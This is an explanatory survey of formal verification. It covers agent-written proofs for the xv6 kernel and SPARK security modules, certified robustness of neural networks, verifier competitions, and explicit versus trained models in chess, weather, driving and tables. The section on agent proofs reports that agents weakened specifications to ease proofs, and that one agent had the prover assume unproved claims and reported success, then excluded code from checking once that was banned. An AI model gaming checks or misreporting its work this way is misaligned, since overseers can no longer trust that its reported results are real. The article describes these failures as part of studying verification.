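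Kaashoek and Zeldovich found ten bugs in the kernel and one in a user program. One of them had stayed hidden because people had tested xv6 only on an emulator, software that imitates the hardware. The emulator started with a memory feature turned on, but under the official hardware specification it starts turned off. On a real machine that followed the specification, the kernel would have received signals it could not handle.

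They also found an error in the hardware model, which allowed one processor to restore access to a piece of memory after another had withdrawn it. The model's developers agreed that this was a mistake. The proof effort exposed it only because a property that should have been provable was not. An error that made proofs easier could have gone unnoticed.

The agents needed a great deal of direction. The two researchers typed 6,058 prompts, typically about 13 words long, and chose the overall method and many of the intermediate specifications themselves. Early on, when the specification and the proof were in the same file, agents sometimes weakened the specification to make the proof easier. Putting them in separate files reduced the problem.

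### What the proofs cost

| Project | What the proof covers | Human effort | Payment for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, by hand | The C code matches its specification | 25 person-years, including the kernel | None |
| CompCert, by hand | Compiled code behaves like the source | 3 person-years | None |
| xv6, by agents | The compiled kernel and several programs | Two researchers over 102 days | Under $3,000 |
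| Three security modules, by agents | No run-time errors | 16 hours of supervision | €150 |

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) presents the security modules, which are encryption and communication software that agents wrote under Philipp's supervision in SPARK, a language designed for verification. The full collection, which includes one module written by a person, has 77,700 lines of code and 49,280 proved claims. Most of the proofs show only that the software is free of run-time errors, such as reading beyond the end of a list. A few parts, including the AES encryption code, are also proved to compute the right result.

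Philipp spent about six hours supervising the agent on one module, and a junior developer had taken about six weeks to do comparable work by hand. The ratio of working time is 40 to 1, or about 20 to 1 when he includes review and preparation. He describes this single comparison as illustrative only.

The xv6 project is also evidence of a large fall in cost. Even if both researchers had worked on it every day, they would have spent less than one person-year, compared with about 20 for the seL4 proof. Trustworthy Systems has put the price of verified, high-assurance software at $200 to $400 per line, so 6,657 lines would cost between $1.3 million and $2.7 million. The $3,000 for Claude subscriptions excludes rented computers and the two researchers' time, and the price per line includes writing the software, whereas xv6 already existed. But these differences are too small to explain the whole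 gap.

Maintenance has also become easier. Any change to xv6 moves instructions around in the compiled kernel and breaks proofs that refer to their locations. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated the proofs for a new version of the code 26 times. The median update took an agent 35 minutes and two prompts, and the longest took 12.2 hours. Few people would have been willing to repair so many proofs by hand after every change.

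These figures compare proofs by agents with proofs by people. Measuring the safety tax requires comparing verified and unverified software from the same agents, and none of these projects reports that comparison. Agents have also made ordinary programming cheaper, so verification may still multiply the cost of a program even though the total is now small.

### Proofs of the wrong thing

As proofs become easier to produce, the specification becomes the weak point. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful answers and found that about 9 per cent of the specifications were too weak, some so weak that a trivial program satisfied them. Another 15 per cent were poor translations from a different language, so in about a quarter of the sample the model had proved something other than what the original task required. Most benchmarks do not test whether a model can write a good specification.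 Of the eight that *P³* (2026) compares, only Verina and CLEVER require the model to write one, and both judge it against an existing reference specification.

Philipp's project shows how such errors get past the proofs. In the SSH software, which lets computers communicate securely, the agent swapped two inputs to the formula for the encryption keys. Every proof passed because nobody had specified the order of the inputs. The mistake was discovered when the program failed to exchange encrypted messages with OpenSSH, an independent implementation. In another module, an encoding routine was correct for the smallest version of an encryption scheme but wrong for the larger ones. Every proof passed there too, and standard test cases for the larger versions revealed the error.

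The agent also found ways around the proof tool. When it could not prove some claims, it told the tool to assume them and reported success. After Philipp banned this, the agent excluded many pieces of code from verification instead. Some code, such as the part that handles network connections, has to be excluded, so he could not ban exclusions automatically and a person still had to check them.

Even experts can overlook a theorem that doesn't prove what it is meant to. Late in the xv6 project, Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked an agent to confirm that all the work was finished. It replied that the proof of crash safety was incomplete. The theorem assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart, so it did not show that files would survive a power failure. An agent had recorded this in a long design document, which the researchers had not read in full. They have since proved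 a theorem that covers files saved before a restart.

As a partial remedy, Ye and colleagues let agents in their benchmark submit a proof that no program could meet a specification, or that the reference program violates it. This revealed several errors that human reviewers had missed. The method catches specifications that are too strict, but a specification that is too weak produces no contradiction, since a program can meet it easily, so someone has to read it. For xv6, the theorem about the console rests on about 4,600 lines of definitions and some 21,000 lines of hardware model, which is far less than the 1.6 million lines of proof but still a lot to read carefully.

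At least a reviewer can check these specifications against a reference, such as the SSH standard, which gives the correct order of the inputs. No such standard exists for recognising a pedestrian in a photograph, because nobody can write down which combinations of pixels show one, and a helpful reply in a conversation is just as hard to define. Verified software comes close to ordinary software at precisely defined jobs such as compiling programs, encrypting messages and storing files. None of the verified systems described here performs perception or conversation. Developers use trained networks for those tasks, and they can currently prove at most a narrower claim about how a particular network behaves.

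## Proving properties of trained networks

Developers can keep a trained network and try to prove properties of it. A program called a verifier treats the trained weights as fixed numbers and the network as one very long formula. Nobody needs to know what any weight means, so this works on opaque networks as well as on those trained to be readable.

The property usually proved is local robustness, which means that a small change to a particular input cannot change the network's answer. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, call a network robust at an image if the correct class gets the highest score for every image within a distance ε of it. The distance is usually the largest change to any single colour value. Each pixel has three such values, from 0 to 255, so ε = 8/255 lets every value in the image change by up to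 eight steps at once, which people barely notice.

Testing cannot prove that a trained network has a property for every variant of an image, because there are too many variants to test. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 colour values. With 17 possible settings for each value, one photograph has up to 17³⁰⁷² variants, a number with about 3,780 digits.

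### Bounds on a two-neuron network

Verifiers calculate bounds that hold for all the variants at once. Suppose a network tells day from night using one number, the brightness at a sensor. Its first neuron outputs the brightness minus 10, and its second outputs the brightness minus 6. Each outputs zero if the result is negative. The network's margin, the score for "day" minus the score for "night", is the second neuron's output minus the first's, minus 1. At a brightness of 10, the margin is 4 − 0 − 1 = 3, so the answer is "day". To prove that this answer is robust for ε = 2, a verifier must show that the margin stays above zero for every brightness from 8 to 12.

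The simplest method, interval bound propagation, calculates the lowest and highest output of each neuron separately and then combines them.

| Brightness | First neuron | Second neuron | Margin from intervals | True margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 12 | 0 to 2 | 2 to 6 | −1 to 5 | 1 to 3 |
| 8 to 10 | 0 | 2 to 4 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 |
| 10 to 12 | 0 to 2 | 4 to 6 | 1 to 5 | 3 |

The method fails over the full range, although the network is robust. The lower bound of −1 combines the second neuron's output at a brightness of 8 with the first neuron's output at 12, and no single input produces both. The verifier therefore branches by splitting the range at 10, where the first neuron switches on, and proves a margin of at least 1 in each half.

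Two cases were enough here because only one neuron could be either on or off. If 30 neurons could be either, there may be more than a billion cases. Good verifiers rule out most of them early and use tighter bounds that track how each neuron depends on the input. But the exact problem is NP-hard, as Melis and colleagues note, so no known method avoids explosive growth in the worst case. Interval bounds also loosen with every layer, which makes deep networks even harder to verify.

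### Clean, attacked and certified accuracy

Research on robustness reports three easily confused kinds of accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share it still classifies correctly after a program has searched for harmful changes within ε. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier has proved that no harmful change exists. Certified accuracy cannot exceed accuracy under attack, and the gap between them is the share of images that no attack has broken but no verifier has proved safe.

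The difference matters because a network can resist attacks without being provable. In adversarial training, developers attack the network while it learns and train it on the altered images. Melis and colleagues compared this with their own method, AD-CERT, using the same seven-layer design on CIFAR-10:

| Training method | ε | Clean accuracy | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 2/255 | 88.7% | 72.4% | About 0 |
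| AD-CERT | 2/255 | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| Adversarial training | 8/255 | 73.6% | 42.0% | About 0 |
| AD-CERT | 8/255 | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |

Each of the two zeros comes from only ten images, and the verifier could not prove the property for any of them within 1,000 seconds. A network with a true rate of 25 per cent would fail on all ten about 6 per cent of the time, so the true rates are low but not necessarily zero.

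AD-CERT is a form of certified training, which trains a network so that a verifier can later prove properties of it. A student network learns to give attacked images the same probabilities that an adversarially trained teacher network gives the clean ones. Training also penalises the student when interval bounds fail to show a safe margin. A stronger penalty makes proofs easier but lowers accuracy on clean images. If the penalty is too weak, verifiers can't handle the network. Training with tighter bounds usually gives worse results than training with these crude intervals, apparently because tighter bounds are harder to optimise.

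### What a certificate costs in accuracy

AD-CERT improves on earlier methods only slightly. At 8/255, the comparable methods in the paper have clean accuracies between 49 and 55 per cent, and all certify between 35 and 36 per cent. Plain interval training, which dates from 2018, certifies 35.3 per cent when well tuned. In a second comparison with the same settings, AD-CERT certified 35.6 per cent, less than 0.1 percentage points above the best earlier result of its kind. SortNet, a network with an unusual architecture, certifies 40.4 per cent but does much worse than AD-CERT at 2/255.

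There has been more progress at 2/255, where interval training certifies 56 per cent and the newer methods certify 64 to 65. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists a network with 83.5 per cent clean and 66.0 per cent certified accuracy, both higher than AD-CERT's. A wider version has 85.4 per cent clean accuracy but only 60.3 per cent certified. The verifier ran out of time on 14.3 per cent of the images for the wide network and 6.6 per cent for the narrow one. If all of those images were safe, certified accuracy would be 74.6 per cent for the wide network and 72.6 per cent for the narrow one, so the wide network's lower certified score may partly reflect the limits of the verifier.

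Ordinary networks are far more accurate on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the best one scores 99.5 per cent on CIFAR-10, so AD-CERT is about 20 points behind at 2/255 and 46 points behind at 8/255. Some of that gap comes from using a small network and some from robust training itself. To measure the effect of robust training separately, Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of 186 adversarially trained networks from a public leaderboard with that of ordinary networks, though none of these scores is certified.

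| Test set and size of change | Robust networks | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to the best ordinary network | Gap to a similar ordinary design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 points | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 points | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 points | 8.5 points |

The last column comes closest to showing how much robust training alone lowers accuracy, but about half of its matches use a related design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap falls to 14.0 points and the CIFAR-10 gap hardly changes.

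The most robust CIFAR-10 network on the leaderboard has 93.6 per cent accuracy on clean images and 75.3 per cent under attack at 8/255. A developer loses about six points of clean accuracy to resist known attacks on three-quarters of the images, and more than 40 points to prove robustness for about a third of them. Giving the verifier more compute can raise a certified score, but it can't recover clean accuracy that the network lost in training.

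Skipping robust training is also unsafe. Melis and colleagues trained one network only on clean images, guided by a robust teacher's outputs. It scored 81.3 per cent on clean images but 0.5 per cent under attack at 8/255.

### Certificates from random noise

Randomized smoothing adds random noise to an image many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer, without calculating bounds inside the network. If that answer is the most common by a wide margin, it must also be the most common for a slightly altered image, because the two images' noisy copies overlap so much.

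In the standard version, the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning answer appears with a probability of at least *p*. No change smaller than σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*) can then alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, this bound, called the certified radius, is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. The certificate is probabilistic because *p* is estimated from a finite sample and has a small chance of being too high. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, add that the sampling for each answer takes a lot of computation, which limits practical use.

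The radius is also measured differently, as the square root of the sum of all the squared changes, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. On a CIFAR-10 image, a radius of 0.5 allows an attacker to change one value by half its range, or each of the 3,072 values by about 2.3 steps out of 255. A certificate at this radius therefore covers ε = 2/255, but not 8/255, which would need a radius of 1.74.

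In *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026) report that plain smoothing with σ = 0.25 has 75.3 per cent clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and certifies 43.4 per cent of images at a radius of 0.5. Their method, HyCAS, reaches 85.4 and 56.7 per cent. Smoothing can handle much larger images because it only needs to run the network. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, HyCAS with σ = 0.5 has 69.2 per cent clean accuracy and certifies 53.9 per cent of images at the same radius, compared with 57.3 and 36.8 per cent for plain smoothing.

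The HyCAS figures need independent confirmation. The method limits how much each block of the network can amplify a change in its input, and the paper claims that a single block at most doubles the change, and so does any stack of blocks. Under the general rule that Lai and colleagues give, the factors multiply, so two such blocks could quadruple a change and ten could amplify it about a thousandfold. The claim about stacks would therefore need an argument specific to this design. Until other researchers have checked it, the figures for plain smoothing are safer to rely on.

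### The annual competition

Verifiers compete every year on the same networks and on hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) ranks seven tools. For each problem, a tool must either prove a property or find an input that violates it. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150.

| Tool | Developers | Score | Problems solved | Wrong or unsupported answers |
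|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | University of Illinois and partners | 1,566.9 | 2,575 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | George Mason University | 1,430.2 | 2,437 | 5 |
| PyRAT | CEA List and Université Paris-Saclay | 1,228.4 | 2,092 | 0 |
| CORA | Technical University of Munich | 987.2 | 1,872 | 2 |
| NNV | Vanderbilt University | 796.4 | 1,101 | 0 |
| nnenum | Stony Brook University | 740.3 | 1,596 | 0 |
| SobolBox | IIT Gandhinagar | 593.3 | 1,439 | 55 |

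These figures cover the main track of 16 benchmarks. In about 42 per cent of the problems it solved, α,β-CROWN found a violation of the property rather than proving it. The scores don't show how much remained unsolved, because the best tool on a benchmark gets 100 however few problems it solves. A better indication is α,β-CROWN's performance on six of the networks that Ladner and colleagues list. It checked each network on 10,000 images and ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 checks, even though developers had trained these networks to be easy to verify. At 1,000 seconds each, those timeouts alone took about 35 days of computing.

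The networks in the 2025 competition ranged from about 100 weights, in an artificial benchmark that tests the verifiers, to 138 million in VGG-16, an image classifier. VGG-16's size overstates what the verifiers can do, because some of its problems allow changes to only one pixel. The standard image benchmarks that allow changes to every pixel use networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million weights. One benchmark tests transformers, the design behind language models, as image classifiers. Its creators made them shallow and narrow so that verifiers could handle them. These transformers have at most 76,000 weights and about 60 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10.

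In 2026 the number of competing tools grew to 13, but the largest network was still VGG-16. α,β-CROWN won again. Vibecheck, which two people at Stony Brook built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second.

When a verifier reports that a property is proved, the guarantee is weaker than a proof checker's. Most verifiers reason about exact arithmetic, but a running network rounds its numbers. In 2025 the organisers found inputs that violated a property on one machine but not on another. Verifiers can also have bugs, and one benchmark tests for them with hidden violations that are hard to find. Kaulen and colleagues hope eventually to require every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

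### Aircraft collision avoidance

The best-known success in this field involves ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its advice came from a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, too large for some aircraft computers. Researchers trained 45 small networks to replace the table. Each has 300 neurons and about 13,000 weights, so together they take up roughly 2.3 megabytes at four bytes per weight. Each network's five inputs are the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs score the possible instructions, such as a strong left turn or no turn.

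Researchers then wrote ten properties that the networks should satisfy. For example, if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not advise that the way is clear. The first attempts to check the properties took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds for each of its 186 ACAS Xu problems.

These properties are much broader than local robustness because they cover whole regions of possible encounters. Experts could write them down because every input has a physical meaning, unlike a single pixel in a photograph. But each proof concerns only one piece of advice. To show that two aircraft will never collide, a verifier also needs a world model of how they move after each piece of advice.

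A benchmark called cersyve includes that step. It combines a controller, a model of its surroundings and a safety condition into one network, and the verifier must then prove that the system can never leave a safe region. This is close to what Dalrymple and colleagues want from guaranteed safe AI, but the combined networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 weights, and the systems have two to six variables.

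### The distance to frontier models

GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion weights, about 1,270 times as many as VGG-16. Some open models have reached a trillion weights, more than 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and over 250,000 times as many as the biggest networks in the standard image benchmarks. Since the work of proving a property can grow exponentially with the number of neurons that switch, a computer 7,000 times faster would not make up for the difference in size.

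A verifier that proved only local robustness would leave most safety questions open, even if it could handle a frontier model. A network that answers "no pedestrian" to every image is perfectly robust. Certified accuracy excludes such cases by counting only correct answers, but this requires test images that people have already labelled. For a new image from the road, a certificate shows only that small changes to the image would not change the answer, which could still be wrong.

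The certified changes are also tiny compared with those a camera encounters. Fog, a shadow or a slight turn of the camera can alter many pixels by far more than eight steps. The competition's MetaRoom benchmark uses camera movements instead of arbitrary pixel changes, but those movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre.

For text, even defining a small change is hard. The safeNLP benchmark includes a network that recognises when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which is then reduced to 30 numbers. Each test takes generated rewordings of a sentence and finds the smallest box that contains all of their lists. The verifier then tries to prove that the network gives the same answer for every point in the box. The box may miss other rewordings and may contain points that match no sentence. The verified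 network has about 4,000 weights, and the proof does not cover the much larger language model that produces its input.

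## Explicit and trained models on the same job: chess, weather, driving and tables

Verifiers can prove so little about large networks that a developer who wants an inspectable system has good reason to keep an explicit model wherever one performs well enough. Researchers have scored explicit and trained models on the same tasks in four fields.

| Field | Explicit model | Trained model | What both share |
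|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Hand-written formula that scores a position | Small neural network | The search for the best move |
| Weather | Equations of atmospheric physics | Network trained on past weather | The estimate of current conditions |
| Driving | Written rules for choosing a path and speed | Network trained by trial and error | A simulator that gives the position of every road user |
| Tables | Sum of readable curves, one for each column | Boosted trees or a neural network | The data and the measure of error |

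### Chess

A chess engine looks ahead through possible moves and replies, but it can rarely follow them to the end of the game, so it stops after a certain number of moves and estimates which side is better off. Stockfish, a free engine, combines these estimates in an alpha-beta search, which skips moves that cannot affect the decision.

Until 2020, Stockfish evaluated positions with a formula that experts had written using chess concepts and tuned over many test games. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* describes the replacement, a small network trained on the scores of millions of positions. A typical move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program recalculates only part of the network and can run it on an ordinary processor.

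The project tested the two evaluations against each other in the same engine and reported the results as Elo ratings. A player rated *d* points above another has an expected score per game of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½.

| Test | Network's wins, draws and losses | Elo gain | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 games, 10 seconds plus 0.1 per move, one thread | 24,193 / 27,264 / 8,543 | 92.8 | 63.0% |
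| 40,000 games, 20 seconds plus 0.2 per move, eight threads | 12,756 / 24,567 / 2,677 | 89.5 | 62.6% |

Both sides had the same time, although the network is slower to calculate. Copeland, in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, says the new version searches about half as fast as the old one. Its estimates were good enough to outweigh the loss of the positions it no longer had time to examine.

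The old formula kept a minor role at first. A change recorded in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200806-1946* (2020) limited the network to positions where the two sides had fairly equal material, because the formula was faster for the others. Developers also hoped to use the formula to find new inputs for the network or improvements to the search. This "did not materialize", according to Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*, the note that accompanied the formula's deletion. By then, the formula made up about a quarter of Stockfish's code and was no longer important to the engine's strength. A clean-up recorded in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20230713-0619* (2023) shows that the formula was gone by mid-July 2023.

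By then the gap had widened. The project's wiki, quoted in the forum post *SF wiki exploration*, puts the old evaluation about 250 Elo points behind, an expected score of 19 per cent. Stockfish 16.1, the first release without the old evaluation, uses a second network for easily decided positions and is up to 27 Elo points stronger than its predecessor.

Stockfish now combines conventional search code with a neural network that evaluates positions. Anyone can still read the search code, check that the moves are legal and follow the line of play it calculates. But nobody can break its estimate of a position down into points for king safety or pawn structure, as they could with the old handwritten formula. The project lost that way of explaining an estimate when it replaced the formula, but the formula had never come with a proof that its estimates were right.

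### Everyday weather

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), which uses the laws of physics to calculate how the atmosphere changes on a grid with points 9 km apart. In February 2025, ECMWF began running a trained network, AIFS, alongside the IFS. AIFS predicts the weather six hours ahead from the current weather and the weather six hours earlier. It then feeds its prediction back in as the current weather, and after 40 steps it has a ten-day forecast.

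Both models start from the same estimate of current conditions, which, according to ECMWF (2025), combines a short earlier forecast with around 60 million observations. AIFS also learned from reconstructions of past weather that a physics model helped produce. It therefore replaces physics in the step from today's weather to next week's, but still depends on physics for its starting point and training data.

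AIFS outperforms the physics model on most measures. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) reports a gain of 12 to 24 hours in the medium range, so AIFS's forecast for six days ahead is about as good as the physics model's for five to five and a half. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026) reports that AIFS's errors are 5 to 15 per cent lower for most variables. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) reports an error about 10 per cent lower for wave height.

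The physics model still has some advantages. In the tests by Moldovan and colleagues, it did better on rainfall above 10 mm, which AIFS predicts too rarely. ECMWF also runs both models as ensembles, sets of about 50 slightly varied forecasts that show the range of possible outcomes. ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* reports improvements of up to 25 per cent for the trained ensemble, but worse temperature forecasts high in the atmosphere. The physics model has also improved. One upgrade, described in an ECMWF newsletter, reduced the number of large errors in its ensemble forecasts of surface temperature and wind by about 10 per cent in the northern mid-latitudes and beyond.

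AIFS produces a ten-day forecast in about two and a half minutes on one graphics processor, after about three days of training on a supercomputer. ECMWF estimates that an AIFS forecast uses roughly 1,000 times less energy than one from the physics model. Some of that saving comes from a coarser grid, with points 28 km apart instead of 9, which leaves AIFS only about a tenth as many points to calculate. But the physics model already uses far more computing and is still behind on most measures, so a developer can't expect it to catch up just by giving it more.

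Scientists can examine the physics model's equations and change the one for evaporation if the model gets evaporation wrong, but AIFS has no such equation. An earlier version of AIFS often predicted negative rainfall. It also predicted more convective rain, the kind that falls from rising warm air, than total rain.

Moldovan and colleagues fixed both faults with a final layer that limits the network's outputs. The layer sets total rainfall to the larger of zero and the network's raw number. The network predicts convective rain as a fraction of the total, and the layer limits that fraction to between 0 and 1 before multiplying it by the total. If the raw fraction is 1.3 and the total is 8 mm, the layer lowers the fraction to 1 and the forecast is 8 mm of convective rain.

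These limits hold for every input, regardless of the weights, so they don't need a verifier to prove them. They also made the rain forecasts more accurate. When the researchers retrained the network without the limit on total rainfall, most of the improvement over the earlier version disappeared. Certified robustness, by contrast, lowers an image classifier's accuracy by many points. The guarantee is very modest, though. The layer doesn't ensure that the forecast conserves energy or mass, and a forecast of 8 mm can be possible and still wrong.

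### Record-breaking weather

A network that learns from past weather might fail when the weather goes beyond anything in its training data. The best-known evidence for this is *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, August 2025). The journal version, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026), counts 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020, with each record set in one grid cell for one calendar month.

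The researchers compared ECMWF's high-resolution physics forecast with three networks, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, but did not test AIFS. The networks mostly had smaller errors over the whole year, but for record-breaking weather the physics forecast had smaller errors at almost every lead time. The networks' errors grew as the weather exceeded the previous record by more, as if their predictions had a soft upper limit.

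Several replies argue that this comparison was unfair because the networks were trained to minimise squared error and therefore predict an average. Suppose the local record is 40 degrees, and the evidence suggests a 30 per cent chance of 41 degrees tomorrow and a 70 per cent chance of 37. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average, 0.3 × 41 + 0.7 × 37 = 38.2 degrees. If the temperature reaches 41, this forecast seems to have missed the record, although it reflected the odds correctly. A single run of a physics model gives one possible outcome, which might be 41 or 37.

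Choosing only the days when a record fell adds to the problem, because it ignores false alarms and so rewards a model that predicts records too often. Zhang and colleagues therefore also checked their result on cases where the forecast, not the observed weather, exceeded the record, and compared false alarms with missed records. The physics model did better in both checks, but both still compared an average with a single possible outcome.

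Ensembles avoid this difficulty because they give probabilities. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two trained ensembles with ECMWF's physics ensemble on heat over land in 2022. It uses the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if a record is broken, 0 if not), so lower is better. A forecast of 30 per cent scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if the record is broken and 0.3² = 0.09 if it isn't.

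| Ensemble | Records hotter than every forecast in the set | Improvement in Brier score for records, three days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Physics model | 39–45% | Baseline |
| Physics model with a statistical correction | 9–16% | 14% |
| WeatherGen (network) | 11–21% | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 (network) | 9–17% | 24% |

The correction in the second row is an explicit model, a short formula for each place that adjusts the ensemble's average and spread to fit past errors and allows for the season. A person can read it, and it recovers more than half of the better network's advantage in Brier score. But it predicts too many records, since only about 72 occurred for every 100 it predicted. Both networks predicted close to the right number.

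The result also depends on the reference data. ECMWF's own starting estimates for 2022 contain 795,818 cases of record heat and the older ERA5 dataset contains 622,799, but only 317,268 appear in both. Most of the networks' advantage disappeared when the forecasts were measured against ERA5, and at some hours the physics ensemble predicted records better. Wessel and colleagues therefore also used measurements from 5,778 weather stations. The networks improved the Brier score for records at these stations by 7 to 19 per cent. Without further correction, 50 to 52 per cent of station records were still hotter than all of the networks' forecasts, compared with 62 to 63 per cent for the physics ensemble.

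Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, tested four trained ensembles on the same year. The trained ensembles beat the physics ensemble on heat and cold records at almost every forecast range, and for heat their lead grew as the thresholds moved further beyond the old record. For wind, their lead faded at larger margins and longer ranges. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) tested single forecasts, like those Zhang and colleagues had tested, after recalibrating them all in the same way. GraphCast and FuXi gave the most information about extremes in most settings.

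Zhang also co-wrote *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which explains much of the disagreement. It found that the physics model tends to score better when only observed records are counted, while networks generally score better when false alarms are included. The networks miss more records, and the physics model raises more false alarms. One of the scores penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as an equal miss. If the record is 40 degrees, a forecast of 39 on a day that reaches 41 adds 1 penalty point, and a forecast of 41 on a day that reaches 39 adds 3. A hospital preparing for a heatwave might want misses penalised more heavily.

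In KIT's *Press Release 040/2026* (2026), Sebastian Engelke, one of Zhang's co-authors, concludes that for the most extreme events "physics-based models remain indispensable". The later results make it hard to argue that physics-based ensembles forecast record heat better. That claim has more support for wind, and the October studies of ensembles did not cover heavy rain. Physics-based models are also indispensable in another sense, because a physics-based system estimates the starting conditions for AIFS and the networks Wessel and colleagues tested.

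### Driving

The nuPlan benchmark tests driving planners in a simulator built from recordings of real traffic. PDM-Hybrid, which won its 2023 contest, combines a rule-based planner called PDM-Closed with a small network that adjusts only the later part of the planned path, so the rules decide what the car does next. PDM-Closed follows the centre of the lane and generates a small set of candidate paths at different speeds and distances from the centre. It simulates each one a few seconds ahead and picks the one that scores best on safety, progress and comfort. If the car brakes unexpectedly, an engineer can list the candidates and see why each of the others scored lower.

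Many learned planners at the time imitated recordings of human drivers. A known weakness of imitation is that small errors add up. Once the car drifts half a metre from where a person would have driven, it is in a situation the recordings don't cover, so its next decision is likely to be worse.

CaRL, a planner from the University of Tübingen, learns by trial and error, so it practises recovering from its own mistakes. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, found that a popular kind of reward, which adds up separate terms for progress, lane position and so on, stopped working well when they trained on larger batches. A simpler reward let them train on 500 million samples in the nuPlan simulator using one eight-processor machine. They report that CaRL is the best learned planner on nuPlan and that it scored 64 on a set of long routes in another simulator, CARLA, far ahead of other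 planners trained by trial and error.

Jaeger and colleagues still described the state of the art in planning as rule-based in April 2025, so the best learned planner was not necessarily the best planner overall. They argue for learned planners because driving involves many rare situations that rules handle badly, such as a mattress in the road or a police officer waving cars through a red light. Engineers have to write and test a new rule for each situation, and each new rule may interfere with the old ones. A learned planner can improve with more practice if the simulator includes such situations.

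Neither planner's score is strong evidence of how it would perform on real roads. Both receive the exact positions of other road users from the simulator, whereas a real car has to work them out from cameras and other sensors. Simulated drivers may also react differently from people. Public evidence that a higher nuPlan score means fewer collisions on the road is hard to find, so the contest supports only the conclusion that a planner relying mainly on written rules can compete with fully learned ones when perception is already solved.

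### Tables

Banks, hospitals and insurers make many predictions from tables whose columns already have a meaning, such as income or age. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that on data like these, readable models can be as accurate as opaque ones, so organisations should not use opaque models for high-stakes decisions.

An explainable boosting machine is a readable model of this kind. It learns one curve for each column, and sometimes a small grid for a pair of columns, then adds up their values. Suppose a bank's model starts every loan applicant at −2. One applicant's income contributes −0.5 and her missed payments contribute +1.5, for a total of −1. The model converts this total into a probability of default of 1 / (1 + e¹), or about 27 per cent. A loan officer can see what each column contributed, and an auditor can plot the curve for income and ask why it jumps at a certain salary.

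Boosted trees are harder to read. They add up the outputs of hundreds or thousands of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. A person can follow any one tree but not the combined result of all of them. TabPFN is a neural network trained in advance on a huge number of artificial tables. It can predict rows in a new table from that table's labelled rows, without further training.

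*TabArena* (2025) compares such methods on 51 datasets. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), these were selected from 1,053 candidates to represent real-world tables. TabArena also uses Elo ratings, treating each dataset as a contest. The possible reduction in the table below is how much the error would fall, on average, if the user switched to the best method for each dataset.

| Method | Type | Elo | Possible reduction in error | Training time per 1,000 rows |
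|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP, tuned and combined | Neural network | 1,569 | 6.4% | 1.8 hours |
| LightGBM, tuned and combined | Boosted trees | 1,532 | 8.3% | 7 minutes |
| CatBoost, default settings | Boosted trees | 1,432 | 9.0% | 7 seconds |
| TabPFNv2, tuned and combined | Pretrained network | 1,414 | 8.3% | 51 minutes |

"Tuned and combined" means the testers tried many settings and merged the resulting models. The ratings of networks and boosted trees are close. The 37-point gap between RealMLP and LightGBM corresponds to an expected score of 55 per cent for the higher-rated model, and their margins of error overlap. TabPFNv2 had the lowest error on 11 datasets, more than any other method near the top, but its results were uneven. These ratings date from June 2025, and a new version of TabPFN has been released since.

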